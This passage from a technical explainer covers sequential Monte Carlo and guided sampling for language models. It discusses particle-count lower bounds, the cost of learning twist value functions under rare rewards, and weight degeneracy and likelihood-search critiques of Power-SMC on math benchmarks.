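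With the paper's parameters for 60 bits, the base model starts with a 0 once in 13 million attempts, and the target deviates from the hidden string equally rarely at each bit. The root mean square error of the log values for complete strings is then 0.14 (a factor of about 1.15) under the base model and 0.025 under the target. Both averages are small because the base model seldom starts with a 0, and the target seldom leaves the hidden string after starting with one. A sampler guided by the estimate starts with a 0 about half the time and then almost always leaves the hidden string, because it has no way to choose among $2^{59}$ continuations.

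The problem shows up in the average of the ratio itself. A wrong bit has a target probability of about one in 13 million, but it makes the estimate about 13 million times too high. These factors cancel, so each additional bit doubles the average ratio for prefixes that start with a 0. The average squared logarithm of the ratio doesn't show this, because squared logarithms grow too slowly to offset such small probabilities.

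In all three constructions, the harmful errors are on prefixes that the base model rarely writes. The target can still depend heavily on those prefixes, because a high score compensates for a low base probability. This mismatch is less of an obstacle when there is only one step. Rohatgi and colleagues cite a single-step algorithm that needs only a small mean squared error under the base model, though the computation it requires depends on coverage. Over many steps, early choices can lead the sampler into a region where the average error under the base model gives almost no information about accuracy.

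Ordinary regression has both of the first two weaknesses because its loss measures an additive error averaged under the base model. In the hidden-string example, an estimate of zero for every prefix has a mean squared error below $10^{-18}$ but is useless. A low loss on held-out answers from the base model therefore can't establish that an estimate is good enough for sampling. To check that, a designer would have to measure ratios on prefixes from the target, which the program can't yet generate.

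### The √H limit for ordinary SMC

Particle methods have further, much milder limits even when the values are good. Golowich and colleagues prove that SMC with base-model proposals can need on the order of $\sqrt H$ particles even when every value is exact. For $H = 10{,}000$ tokens, that is about 100 particles rather than $10^{18}$.

In their example, each bit from the base model is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and every 1 doubles the score, so under the target each bit is 1 with probability 2/3. With two particles, SMC draws two 0s a quarter of the time and two 1s a quarter of the time, which fixes the next output bit. Otherwise the particles have weights 1 and 2, and the 1 survives resampling with probability 2/3. The next output bit is therefore 1 with probability 7/12, or about 0.583, instead of 0.667.

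The cause is the interference between particles that SMC with rejection sampling removes: a 1 gains less when many other particles have also drawn one. With $N$ particles, a 1 comes out with probability

$$p_N = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2A}{N+A}\right] \approx \frac23 - \frac{4}{27N},$$

where $A$ is the number of particles that draw a 1. The output bits are independent of one another, so the whole error is a coin with a slightly wrong bias.

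Over $H$ bits, the output has about $0.15H/N$ too few 1s on average, while the number of 1s fluctuates by about $0.47\sqrt H$. The shortage is therefore easy to detect when $N$ is much smaller than $\sqrt H$. At 10,000 bits, the total variation distance is about 0.89 with ten particles, 0.13 with a hundred and 0.013 with a thousand.

Golowich and colleagues leave open where the true requirement lies between $\sqrt H$ and the $H^2$ of their upper bound.

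How a method selects its particles can matter much more than how many it keeps. Beam search extends all its partial answers and keeps those with the highest values. Rohatgi and colleagues show that it can need exponentially many partial answers to find a good answer, even with exact values. In a 60-bit version of their example, strings that start with a 1 all have a reward of about two billionths. Strings that start with a 0 have a reward of 1 if their last 30 bits are all zero, and 0 otherwise. Halfway through, every prefix that starts with a 1 has twice the value of every prefix that starts with a 0. Beam search therefore discards every prefix that starts with a 0 unless it keeps more than $2^{29}$ prefixes, about half a billion. By contrast, a sample from the target has a reward of 1 a third of the time.

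### Choosing particles without looking ahead

The $\sqrt H$ result concerns one algorithm, but Golowich and colleagues also prove a limit for a broad class that they call myopic particle filters. Such a method keeps at most $N$ prefixes at each length, each extending one it kept at the previous length. When it chooses prefixes of length $h$, it may use values for lengths up to $h$ but not beyond. It can otherwise use any selection rule, and may even evaluate every prefix of the current length without those evaluations counting toward its computation. SMC is myopic, with or without rejection sampling.

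The theorem assumes that one token can raise the true value by at most a factor of 2, and that all estimates are within a factor of $e^3$, about 20, of the true values. With at most

$$N = \frac{\log H}{4 \log\log H}$$

particles, every myopic method fails on some input once $H$ is large enough. Specifically, there is a set of answers to which the target gives a probability of at least 1/2 and the method gives less than $H^{-1/5}$.

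The proof builds the hard inputs one particle at a time. For one particle, the target favors a hidden string, and the estimate lags by a token, so it reveals each favored letter only after the particle has chosen its own. The particle therefore matches the hidden string at about half the positions, while answers from the target match it noticeably more often.

For two particles, the proof divides the answer into blocks. The estimate doesn't show which first letter the target favors in a block until the block ends, and the letters in between contain a copy of the one-particle problem. If both particles have the same first letter, that letter was a blind guess. If they have different first letters, each is alone in its copy of the one-particle problem and is likely to fail. The answer contains many blocks, so wrong guesses accumulate. For three particles, each block contains the two-particle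 problem, and so on. Each additional particle requires a much longer answer, so the bound grows only slightly more slowly than $\log H$.

The bound matters little in practice at realistic lengths. With natural logarithms, the formula reaches two particles only at about 200 billion tokens. But it shows that no fixed number of particles is enough for all lengths, even though the estimates never get worse. At each length, the intermediate target gives every prefix at least 1/400 of its probability under the true target, so a few thousand independent draws from it would probably include good prefixes. A myopic method can't make these independent draws because it can only extend the prefixes it has kept.

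Looking ahead removes the difficulty in the simplest case, where the estimate lags by exactly one token. Averaging the estimate over the next token then gives the true value of the current prefix, so a program that evaluated two-token continuations could use these averages as its guide and sample exactly. In the nested construction, the program would have to look ahead to the end of a block. The theorem doesn't apply to VGB, the backtracking method, because VGB can revise earlier choices based on later values.

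As of March 2026, Golowich and colleagues listed as open the gap between the lower bound of nearly $\log H$ particles and their polynomial upper bounds. They also asked for a proof that no algorithm, whether or not it looks ahead, can tolerate constant-factor errors with substantially fewer than $H^2$ queries. Without that proof, such an algorithm remains possible.

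## What it costs to learn the value function

The guarantees for sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) and backtracking assume that a value estimate is already available. If producing that estimate takes about $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ samples, the exponential computation has only moved from sampling to training. According to *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), exact values were still generally intractable in October 2026, and designers either write twist functions by hand or learn them.

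### Counting and sampling

The logical formulas in Sinclair and Jerrum's work show why exact values are intractable to compute. With a uniform base model, the value of the empty prefix is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, so computing it means counting them. Approximating the value is also hard in the worst case. An estimate within any constant factor of the true value is zero exactly when the formula has no solution, so computing one would solve satisfiability, which is NP-complete.

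In 1986 Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved that, for self-reducible problems, a polynomial-time method for either approximate counting or approximate sampling gives a polynomial-time method for the other. A language model with a score is self-reducible because a prompt followed by a prefix is just a longer prompt.

Token-level guidance and backtracking turn counts into samples. To go the other way, apply the next-token identity along any completion $y$ with a positive score:

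$$V^{\star}(y_{\le h}) = \tau(y) \prod_{j=h+1}^{H} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid y_{<j})}{\pi^{\star}(y_j \mid y_{<j})}.$$

The numerators come from the base model. To estimate a denominator, the program draws many target answers that continue the current prefix, records the frequency of the most common next token, and appends that token to the prefix. With two possible tokens, that frequency is at least about one half, so a million draws per step estimate each factor to within 0.1%. Over 100 steps, the errors combine to about 1%, and the program draws $10^8$ target samples in total.

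So for any class of self-reducible problems where sampling is hard, computing good values is also hard.

The most direct way to estimate a prefix's value is to complete the prefix $M$ times with the base model and average the scores. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates the value of a whole prompt this way. If a completion succeeds with probability $p$, the program needs about $1/p$ completions to get one success. In the three-letter example, it needs 8 completions when five letters remain and 640 million when fifty remain. The estimates take little computation near the end of the string, but at the start they take as much as whole-string rejection.

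### Four training losses

A trained network can share information between prefixes, unlike a separate average for each prefix. Zhao and colleagues compare four ways to train such a network. In the table, $\pi^{\star}_h$ is the target's distribution over prefixes of length $h$, $\pi_h$ is the intermediate target that the network's value estimate defines, and $\bar V$ is the average of the same estimate one token later. Each method sums its loss over all prefix lengths.

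| Method | Loss at length $h$ | Samples it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on rollouts | $\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V(y_{\le h}) - \tau(y))^2\big]$ | prefixes from any source, completed by the base model |
| Soft Bellman loss | $\mathbb{E}\big[(\log \hat V(y_{\le h}) - \log \bar V(y_{\le h}))^2\big]$ | prefixes from any source, and some scored complete answers |
| Classification (SIXO) | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\star}}\big[\log(1 + 1/\hat V)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log(1 + \hat V)\big]$ | prefixes from the target and from the base model |
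| Contrastive twist learning | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\star}_h \,\Vert\, \pi_h)$ | prefixes from the target and from $\pi_h$ |

FUDGE and Controlled Decoding learn the value function by regression on rollouts. FUDGE replaces the squared error with the cross-entropy of a yes-or-no prediction, which is minimized by the same function. The prefixes may come from anywhere, but the completions must come from the base model, because the value is an average over that model's completions. The regression loss controls the difference between the estimate and the true value, but not their ratio.

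The soft Bellman loss compares the estimate with itself, so it controls an average version of the Bellman error. Because it uses logarithms, it measures ratios. The true score replaces $\bar V$ only at full length, so it affects early prefixes only through estimates that are still being trained. The logarithm of a zero score is infinite, so a hard constraint needs a small positive floor. Controlled Decoding also has a one-step version without logarithms, which avoids this problem.

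SIXO, which Dieterich Lawson and colleagues published in 2022, trains a classifier to distinguish the target's prefixes from the base model's. When it is trained on equal numbers of both, the best classifier assigns each prefix odds of $\pi^{\star}_h/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which equal $V^{\star}/Z$ by the identity for prefixes, and the constant $Z$ makes no difference to a twist function. The loss therefore controls the error in this ratio, averaged over both kinds of prefix.

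Zhao and colleagues proposed contrastive twist learning. Its updates raise the estimate on prefixes from the target and lower it on prefixes from $\pi_h$, until the two distributions match. They chose the direction of the KL divergence that penalizes estimates that are too low on prefixes likely under the target, because SMC might otherwise discard those prefixes early.

The bound by Golowich and colleagues for SMC uses the chi-squared divergence between the same two distributions, which can be large even when the KL divergence is small. In the earlier case, where one in a million of the target's prefixes has an estimate $10^{12}$ times too low, the chi-squared divergence is about a million, while the KL divergence is only 0.00003 nats. The error would therefore have little effect on contrastive training. Their second theorem, which counts such prefixes as a small chance of failure, fits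 this kind of training better.

The last two losses need samples from the target to train a sampler for it. Zhao and colleagues list three sources. Rejection sampling works if the base model succeeds often enough. SMC with the current, partly trained twists gives approximate samples. For some tasks, ordinary sampling from the base model gives exact samples. In infilling, for example, the model must write 15 tokens that lead up to 10 given ones. If the base model writes 25 tokens and the program treats the last 10 as given, the first 15 are an exact sample from that target. But the program can't choose the 10 tokens, so this only produces training data for endings that the base model tends to write.

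### When the base model never succeeds

Suppose that the base model succeeds with probability $e^{-40}$, roughly as in the three-letter example with 100 letters. The chance that a million rollouts include a success is then about one in 240 billion, so in practice every label is zero. Regression fits an estimate of zero everywhere and reaches a perfect training loss. The soft Bellman loss passes the same floor value back from every answer, and the other two methods have no target samples to learn from. The first success takes about $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ rollouts on average, as many as whole-answer rejection needs for one sample.

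Reinforcement learning, which changes the model's own weights to increase reward, has the same difficulty. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) explains that zero rewards give zero gradients, so the model never changes. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), the task was to produce a specific string. A model that had first been trained on the string quickly learned to maximize the reward, while an unmodified Qwen3-8B never generated it during training and learned nothing.

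*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves a lower bound of this kind. The learner can draw answers from the base model, or from any model in a family that reweights it, and can ask for the rewards of the answers it draws. The log weights are linear in $d$ numerical features of an answer. In the proof, one good answer is hidden. The learner can find it by searching through the possible reweightings, which takes time exponential in $d$, or by drawing from the base model until it turns up, which takes about as many draws as the sequence-level coverage.

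For rewards between 0 and 1, a temperature $\beta$ of 1/40 and at least 64,000 features, the bound is of order $e^{20}$, or about 500 million draws, unless the coverage is smaller. The only other way to avoid this many draws is to check the rewards of an eighth of all possible answers. Known algorithms need only polynomially many reward queries, whatever the coverage, but they lack a fast way to find the answers worth querying.

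Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, whose number of draws during training is proportional to the coverage, up to polynomial factors. After training, each answer can still take about as many draws as the coverage, because the learned sampler uses rejection sampling from the base model.

They replace sequence-level coverage with token-level coverage by also assuming that the target's next-token probabilities have the simple form given by known features. Low token-level coverage alone isn't enough to make training fast, since the hidden string of 60 random bits has a token-level coverage of only 2 and still takes exponential time to find. Known features help because they let the learner use a success after one prefix to learn about many others.

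### Finding the first successes

Designers who face a rare target usually try to supply easier successes to start from. In the three-letter example, they could train a sampler for strings with no c in the first 5 letters, then in the first 10, and so on. Each stage adds 2.0 nats, so an exact sampler for one stage meets the next stage's condition in 13% of its draws. Twenty such stages replace a single jump of 40.5 nats. With an exponentiated reward, the designer can instead start at a high temperature and lower it gradually. (Tempering does nothing for a score of 0 or 1, because powers of 0 and 1 leave it unchanged.)

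Staging requires intermediate targets, and each trained sampler must be good enough to supply data for the next. The hidden string has no useful stages, because a partial match earns no credit. Even where partial credit exists, it may not lead to full success. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes coding problems on which no attempt passed every test. Rewarding the share of tests passed allowed the model to start learning, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing all tests. A second phase rewarded only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps of exploration, though by then there were some successes to learn from.

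Known solutions can also supply prefixes. Regression allows prefixes from anywhere, so rollouts can start halfway through a correct answer. *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026) tried this in reinforcement learning, on mathematics problems that a small vision-language model rarely solved. The model's accuracy rose from 7.2% to 34.4% when it was given the first half of a reference solution. This method needs a reference solution for each training problem, and it gives values only along solution paths that are already known. The paper also found that correct answers seemed rare partly because of how they were scored. On the full set of problems, the model scored 3.5% under a rule that required a particular answer format, and 43.4% when the same outputs were judged by meaning.

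A network can also learn from prompts on which the base model succeeds and apply what it learned to harder ones. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* found that mixing in easier samples let the model start improving when several other methods failed completely, and that the gains could transfer to tasks the model had never solved. Transfer requires that similar steps earn reward on the easy and hard prompts, which a designer can test only after seeing some successes on the hard ones.

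Sometimes the designer knows enough to write a twist by hand instead of training one. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* suggests rewarding partial sentences that contain words typical of the desired grammatical construction. This twist leaves the final target unchanged, and it can lower the variance of the weights if the cues predict success.

### Experiments with learned twists

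In 2024 Zhao and colleagues tested whether a sampler could learn a rare target from its own approximate samples. They used TinyStories, a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, and conditioned it on producing stories that a classifier scored as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of stories to find one, so the target is about 12 to 14 nats from the base model.

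They measured success by the gap between their lower and upper bounds on $\log Z$. This gap is at least the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the program's output and the target, so a small gap means the sampler is nearly exact.

Importance sampling from the base model generally produced no story that met the threshold. SMC with base-model proposals and contrastively trained twists eventually closed the gap, and using the twists to propose tokens closed it with orders of magnitude fewer particles. Resampling made no visible difference with the twist proposals, because they already incorporated the information learned in training. So for one rare target and one small model, training that began with approximate samples did lead to good ones.

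A second set of experiments compared training methods. The guided sampler $q$ has known probabilities, so with $\log Z$ pinned down its distance from the target follows from

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\star} \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^{\star}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\tau(y)}{q(y)}\right] - \log Z.$$

The exponential of this divergence is roughly the number of guided answers that importance sampling still needs. The next table gives the divergence in nats, with that number in brackets. The toxicity and review targets weight each text by a classifier's probability instead of applying a threshold. The last two rows are methods that tune the model itself. Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimizes the divergence in the table, and the widely used PPO minimizes the reverse divergence.

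| Training method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.07 (3) | 0.47 (1.6) | 8.87 (7,100) |
| Soft Bellman loss | 1.42 (4) | 0.81 (2.2) | 14.96 (3.1 million) |
| SIXO | 1.98 (7) | 0.59 (1.8) | 7.43 (1,700) |
| FUDGE | 2.00 (7) | 0.77 (2.2) | 19.85 (420 million) |
| DPG | 1.12 (3) | 0.57 (1.8) | 4.90 (130) |
| PPO | 1.32 (4) | 0.87 (2.4) | 14.07 (1.3 million) |

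Every method leaves little to correct on the first two tasks, but the toxicity task was not hard even for the base model. Kim, Nam and Lee later measured an acceptance rate of 0.99% for the same model, prompt and classifier, so rejection sampling needs about 100 stories per exact sample. If the stories had similar lengths, that rate and the average toxicity of the accepted stories (0.378) imply that the base model is at most 3.6 nats from the target, which corresponds to about 38 draws.

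The methods differ much more on infilling. The figures are averages over 2,000 different endings, so the harder endings need more draws than the table shows. The three methods with the lowest divergences were all trained on exact samples from the target. FUDGE learned from the probability that the base model would write ten particular tokens, which is close to zero after almost any beginning, and this may be why it did worst. The model tuned with DPG needed fewer draws than any of the twists. These texts are only 25 tokens long, so the results don't show how training errors grow with length.

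### Retraining on the sampler's own answers

Iterating between sampling and training predates its use with language models. Guarniero, Johansen and Lee (2017) ran SMC on time-series models, refitted the twists to the resulting particles and repeated, and Heng and colleagues developed the idea further as controlled SMC. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, applied the iterative approach to a version of the toxicity task that raises the classifier's probability to the tenth power, which lowers the acceptance rate to 0.06%.

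Their method also updates the base model. It trains twists, runs SMC with 100 particles, fine-tunes the model on the output, and trains new twists for the tuned model. To keep the original target, it multiplies the score by the ratio of the original model's probability to the tuned model's. Over two rounds, the samples' average toxicity came closer to the target's, and SMC needed fewer particles to approach it. The divergence of the target from the guided sampler fell from 7.97 nats to 7.03 and then 7.02.

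By these divergences, all three guided samplers were farther from the target than the base model they started with. An acceptance rate of 0.06% means that $-\log Z$ is about 7.4. The target's stories have an average toxicity of 0.913, so their average log score is at most $10 \ln 0.913$, or $-0.9$. Adding the two puts the base model at most about 6.6 nats from the target, even allowing for rounding. A sampler can produce very toxic stories and still rarely or never produce some kinds that the target includes, and this direction of the KL divergence penalizes such gaps heavily. Retraining on the sampler's own answers can't easily fill the gaps, because a kind of story that never appears among the particles never enters the training data.

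In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) generate a random number of tokens with the current guided sampler, then let the base model finish the answer. The labels are then correct for $V^{\star}$, and the training prefixes resemble those that the sampler produces in use. An estimate trained only on the base model's prefixes may be inaccurate on the sampler's prefixes.

For a reward of 0 or 1, the network predicts the probability $p$ that the base model will succeed. The value at any temperature $\beta$ is then $V^{\star} = 1 + p\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$, so one network works for all temperatures. Small errors in $p$ matter at low temperatures. With $\beta = 0.1$, increasing $p$ from 0 to 0.001 raises the value from 1 to 23.

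Zhou and colleagues prove that the method converges if the network can represent the true reward distribution. Their error bound contains the largest value, over the base model's prefixes, of

$$\frac{e^{R_{\max}/\beta}}{V^{\star}(y_{\le h})},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The number of training rounds has to exceed this ratio before the bound becomes useful. For a reward of 0 or 1, the ratio is about $1/p$ when successes are not too rare, and it never exceeds $e^{1/\beta}$. That ceiling is 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ at $\beta = 1/40$. This is only an upper bound, but it grows in the same way as the lower bound of Foster and colleagues.

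The experiments were far from that regime. The base models, Llama models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, already solved between 25% and 83% of the mathematics problems. At these success rates, training has plenty of successes to learn from, and the exponential dependence on KL hardly matters. Using every prefix after the switch as a training example, instead of one per rollout, raised validation accuracy by 1.8 points on grade-school problems and 2.9 on competition problems. A second round of training, with prefixes from the newly guided sampler, added about one point on each, and further rounds brought no major improvement.

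### Spreading the cost over many samples

A large training run may be worthwhile if the sampler will be used heavily. Suppose training takes a billion rollouts and rejection sampling takes 200,000 per answer. If guided sampling takes almost no compute by comparison, the two methods will have used equal compute after about 5,000 answers, and guidance will use less from then on.

*Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) makes this trade for models that generate discrete data by removing noise step by step. Averaging $M$ sampled outcomes estimates a twist more accurately as $M$ grows, but the running time grows in proportion to $M$. The paper instead trains a network with a contrastive loss to estimate the twist in a single evaluation.

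The network adds computation to every later sample. Kim and colleagues point out that SMC evaluates the twist too often for large networks to be practical, so they used a small one despite its limited accuracy. Zhou and colleagues guided a 70-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter network, which raised the larger model's accuracy on competition problems from 60.6% to 63.1%. In their tests, a network that evaluates each candidate token separately was about one percentage point more accurate than one that scores the whole vocabulary at once, but it needed more computation per token.

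Using the same value function for many answers spreads the training compute across them, which helps when the divergence is moderate but very little when it is large. If training requires successes that occur with probability $e^{-40}$, finding the first one takes about 240 billion rollouts per answer, even when spread over a million answers.

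## Weight degeneracy and task performance in language-model experiments

When training a value function is impractical, sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) can use an existing estimate instead, such as the model's own probabilities or a published reward model. Many papers from 2025 and 2026 do this, mostly on mathematics problems, and they often report higher accuracy than ordinary sampling. Several also find that the population collapses, so that nearly all the finished answers descend from a few partial ones. A collapsed population can be far from the target distribution and still contain a correct answer, so accuracy scores are weak evidence that a method samples from its target with little compute.

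### Signs of a degenerate population

Weight degeneracy usually shows up as a fall in the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted particles that would be as informative as the weighted population. Resampling raises this number but does not restore lost diversity. Suppose 8 of 64 particles carry all the weight in equal shares, so the effective sample size is 8. Resampling produces 64 equally weighted particles and an effective sample size of 64, but the particles are copies of only eight prefixes. If a program records the effective sample size only after resampling, the recorded value will stay high throughout the run despite this loss.

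Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling*, therefore also track the number of original particles that still have descendants, which can never rise, and the number of different finished answers. Resampling can't reset either count. When both are low, the outputs are nearly identical.

The harm this does depends on what the program returns. A single answer per run can still be a good sample, as in the earlier example with 10,000 letters. But if the program votes among a run's final particles, or counts them as separate attempts at a problem, those particles need to differ from one another.

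### Power-SMC

The fullest record of such a collapse concerns a target that needs no reward model. The power distribution raises the base model's probability of each whole answer to a power $\alpha > 1$ and rescales:

$$\pi_\alpha(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}.$$

This is the target for the score $\tau(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha-1}$, so it favors answers that are already probable under the model. In 2025 Aayush Karan and Yilun Du proposed sampling from it to improve reasoning without further training. They used a Metropolis–Hastings chain that repeatedly regenerates the end of an answer, which is slow because its steps must run one after another. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues replaced the chain with SMC in *Power-SMC* (February 2026).

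The exact value of a prefix has two factors:

$$V^{\star}(y_{\le h}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le h})^{\alpha-1}\, F(y_{\le h}), \qquad F(y_{\le h}) = \sum_{z} \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le h})^{\alpha},$$

where the sum runs over all completions $z$. The first factor is known as soon as the model has written the prefix. The second, the future value, is large when the model will be confident about the rest of the answer, and nobody can compute it directly. Power-SMC uses the first factor as its twist function and leaves out the second. The twist-induced proposal is then ordinary sampling at temperature $1/\alpha$, and the weight at each step is the sum of the next-token probabilities, each raised to the power $\alpha$.

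This weight is smaller when the next word is more uncertain. With $\alpha = 4$, a prefix where the model gives one word 90% and another 10% gets a weight of 0.66. A prefix where two words are equally likely gets 0.125, about five times less, so one such difference between two particles separates their log weights by 1.7 nats. If the log weights are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation of only 1.4 nats reduces the effective sample size from 64 to 8.

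The omitted factor can also be very large. Suppose one opening leads to 20 more choices between two equally likely options than another opening does. Each extra choice divides $F$ by 8, so the relative error of the twist is $8^{20}$, or about $10^{18}$. The polynomial guarantees for SMC require an error that stays bounded as answers get longer, but this error has no such bound.

Azizi and colleagues used 64 particles and $\alpha = 4$. They checked the weights every 64 tokens and resampled when the effective sample size fell below 32. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the model Qwen2.5-7B scored 49.8% with ordinary sampling, 62.8% at temperature 1/4, 70.6% with Metropolis–Hastings and 71.5% with Power-SMC. The chain took 28 times as long as ordinary sampling, and Power-SMC took 1.6 times as long. (Power-SMC still generates 64 answers. It is fast because the hardware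 processes them in parallel.)

To slow the collapse, Azizi and colleagues raise the power gradually from 1 to 4 over the first tokens, with correction weights that leave the final target unchanged. They tested different ramp lengths on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Tokens over which the power rises | Effective sample size at first check | Distinct prefixes kept per resampling | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
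| 0 | 14.5 | 10 | 74.0% |
| 100 | 27.5 | 14 | 76.2% |
| 400 | 48.0 | 21 | 75.4% |

The longest ramp kept the most diverse population but did not give the best accuracy. Azizi and colleagues suggest that with a slow ramp, particles settle into weak approaches before their weights differ enough to separate them. In a separate test, switching resampling off reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6%, so resampling helped on this benchmark even though it left few distinct prefixes.

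### Sampling or likelihood search

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that power-sampling methods search for likely text rather than sample from the power distribution. They ran Power-SMC with 64 particles and $\alpha = 4$. Between resamplings, the effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final particles had six distinct prefixes among them.

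Six prefixes show that the particles of one run are a poor set of samples, but not that a single answer drawn from each of many runs has the wrong distribution. More direct evidence on that question comes from one MATH500 problem, for which Talwar and colleagues plotted the log-likelihoods of the sampled answers at powers of 1.5, 2 and 4. A correct sampler should produce likelier answers as the power rises, but the log-likelihoods of Power-SMC's answers stayed in much the same narrow band. Shared ancestry would make the band narrow in any single run, but an accurate sampler would still respond to the change in power.

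The two groups also measured diversity differently. Azizi and colleagues drew up to 16 independent samples per problem and counted it as solved if any sample was correct. Power-SMC reached about 98%, almost the same as the Metropolis–Hastings chain, while a model tuned with reinforcement learning leveled off near 90%. Talwar and colleagues looked at particles within a single run and found much less benefit from adding more, but both results can be right because the measurements differ. Azizi and colleagues take Power-SMC's match with the chain as confirmation that both methods sample the power distribution, but two methods that just favor likely text could also match.

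Talwar and colleagues raise a similar objection to the chain itself. As the power rises, its acceptance test depends almost entirely on which answer is more likely. In a 400-step comparison, the chain behaved increasingly like a program that accepts only improvements, and it stopped exploring.

A third approach, from Xiaotong Ji and colleagues in 2026, estimates the missing factor $F$ by letting the base model continue each candidate several times and averaging the continuations' probabilities raised to the power $\alpha - 1$. Talwar and colleagues point out that these terms can differ by hundreds of nats, so the largest one determines the average. With $\alpha = 4$, a continuation whose log-likelihood is 10 nats above the others contributes $10^{13}$ times as much as each of them. The method then effectively picks the candidate with the most likely single continuation. The base model may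 seldom write the continuations that dominate $F$, so a reliable average again needs about $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ samples, as in importance sampling, where the divergence is now between the powered and the ordinary distribution of continuations.

If the benefit comes from selecting likely text, a simpler selection rule should provide it too. Talwar and colleagues tested one, which they call best-of-N with resampling. It generates 16 answers in parallel at temperature 1/4, and after every 64 tokens it keeps the four most likely prefixes and copies them. It uses no importance weights and doesn't target any particular distribution. They also tested ordinary best-of-N, which picks the finished answer with the highest average log-likelihood per token. Besides MATH500, they used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

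| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: MATH500 / GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: MATH500 / GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini: MATH500 / GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1/4 | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Best-of-N, mean likelihood | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Model tuned towards the power distribution | failed / failed | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

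On MATH500, the resampling baseline recovered 80% to 100% of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling. On GPQA, the baseline did worse than low-temperature sampling with every model, and ordinary best-of-N slightly beat Power-SMC. Azizi and colleagues had reported a larger advantage for Power-SMC over best-of-N on MATH500, 71.5% against 67.0% with 64 answers each, but they drew the best-of-N answers from the unmodified base model, not at a low temperature.

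The last row of the table tests the target distribution itself. Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned each model to minimize the KL divergence of its output from the power distribution. They can track this divergence during training only up to an unknown constant, so they know that it fell but not how close it came to zero. The tuned Instruct model had the best scores on both benchmarks. They write that best-of-N beat the tuned models on GPQA, but the scores show the opposite. On MATH500, Phi-3.5-mini gained less from tuning than from Power-SMC. The untuned base model, Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed into very short answers.

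This last failure follows from the target distribution. Suppose a model gives a bare one-word reply 1% of the time, and otherwise writes one of $10^{30}$ equally likely worked solutions. With $\alpha = 4$, the bare reply has an unnormalized probability of $10^{-8}$, and all the worked solutions together have about $10^{-90}$. An exact sampler would therefore return the bare reply almost every time. A method that samples this target inaccurately can be more useful than an exact sampler, so a method's task accuracy doesn't measure its sampling error.

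### Estimating the future value

Other groups accept that Power-SMC's particles collapse and try to prevent it. In *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) add an estimate of the missing factor to the resampling step. When the program resamples, it samples two short continuations of each uncertain prefix from the base model and raises the survival chances of prefixes with likely continuations. It uses only the square root of the estimate, which limits the influence of any one continuation. A version that uses less compute trains a small network to predict the result. Everything else stays the same, so comparing the versions isolates the effect of the estimate.

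| Model | Benchmark | No future value | Short continuations | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 74.4% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 32.3% | 42.9% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 72.6% | 73.6% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 35.4% | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH500 | 45.4% | 46.2% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GPQA | 33.3% | 32.3% | 32.3% |

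The largest gain, on GPQA, is 21 more correct answers out of 198. Most of the other gains are small enough to be due to chance, since each figure comes from a single run. DeepSeek's answers to GPQA questions had a median length of 27 characters, which left little for resampling to improve.

The objection from Talwar and colleagues applies less strongly here because short continuations vary less than complete ones, though they also carry less information about the rest of the answer. A rough estimate of $F$ may still rank prefixes usefully when it is far from the true value, but then the improvement in accuracy is not evidence that the output is close to the power distribution.

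### Sharpening answers instead of whole texts

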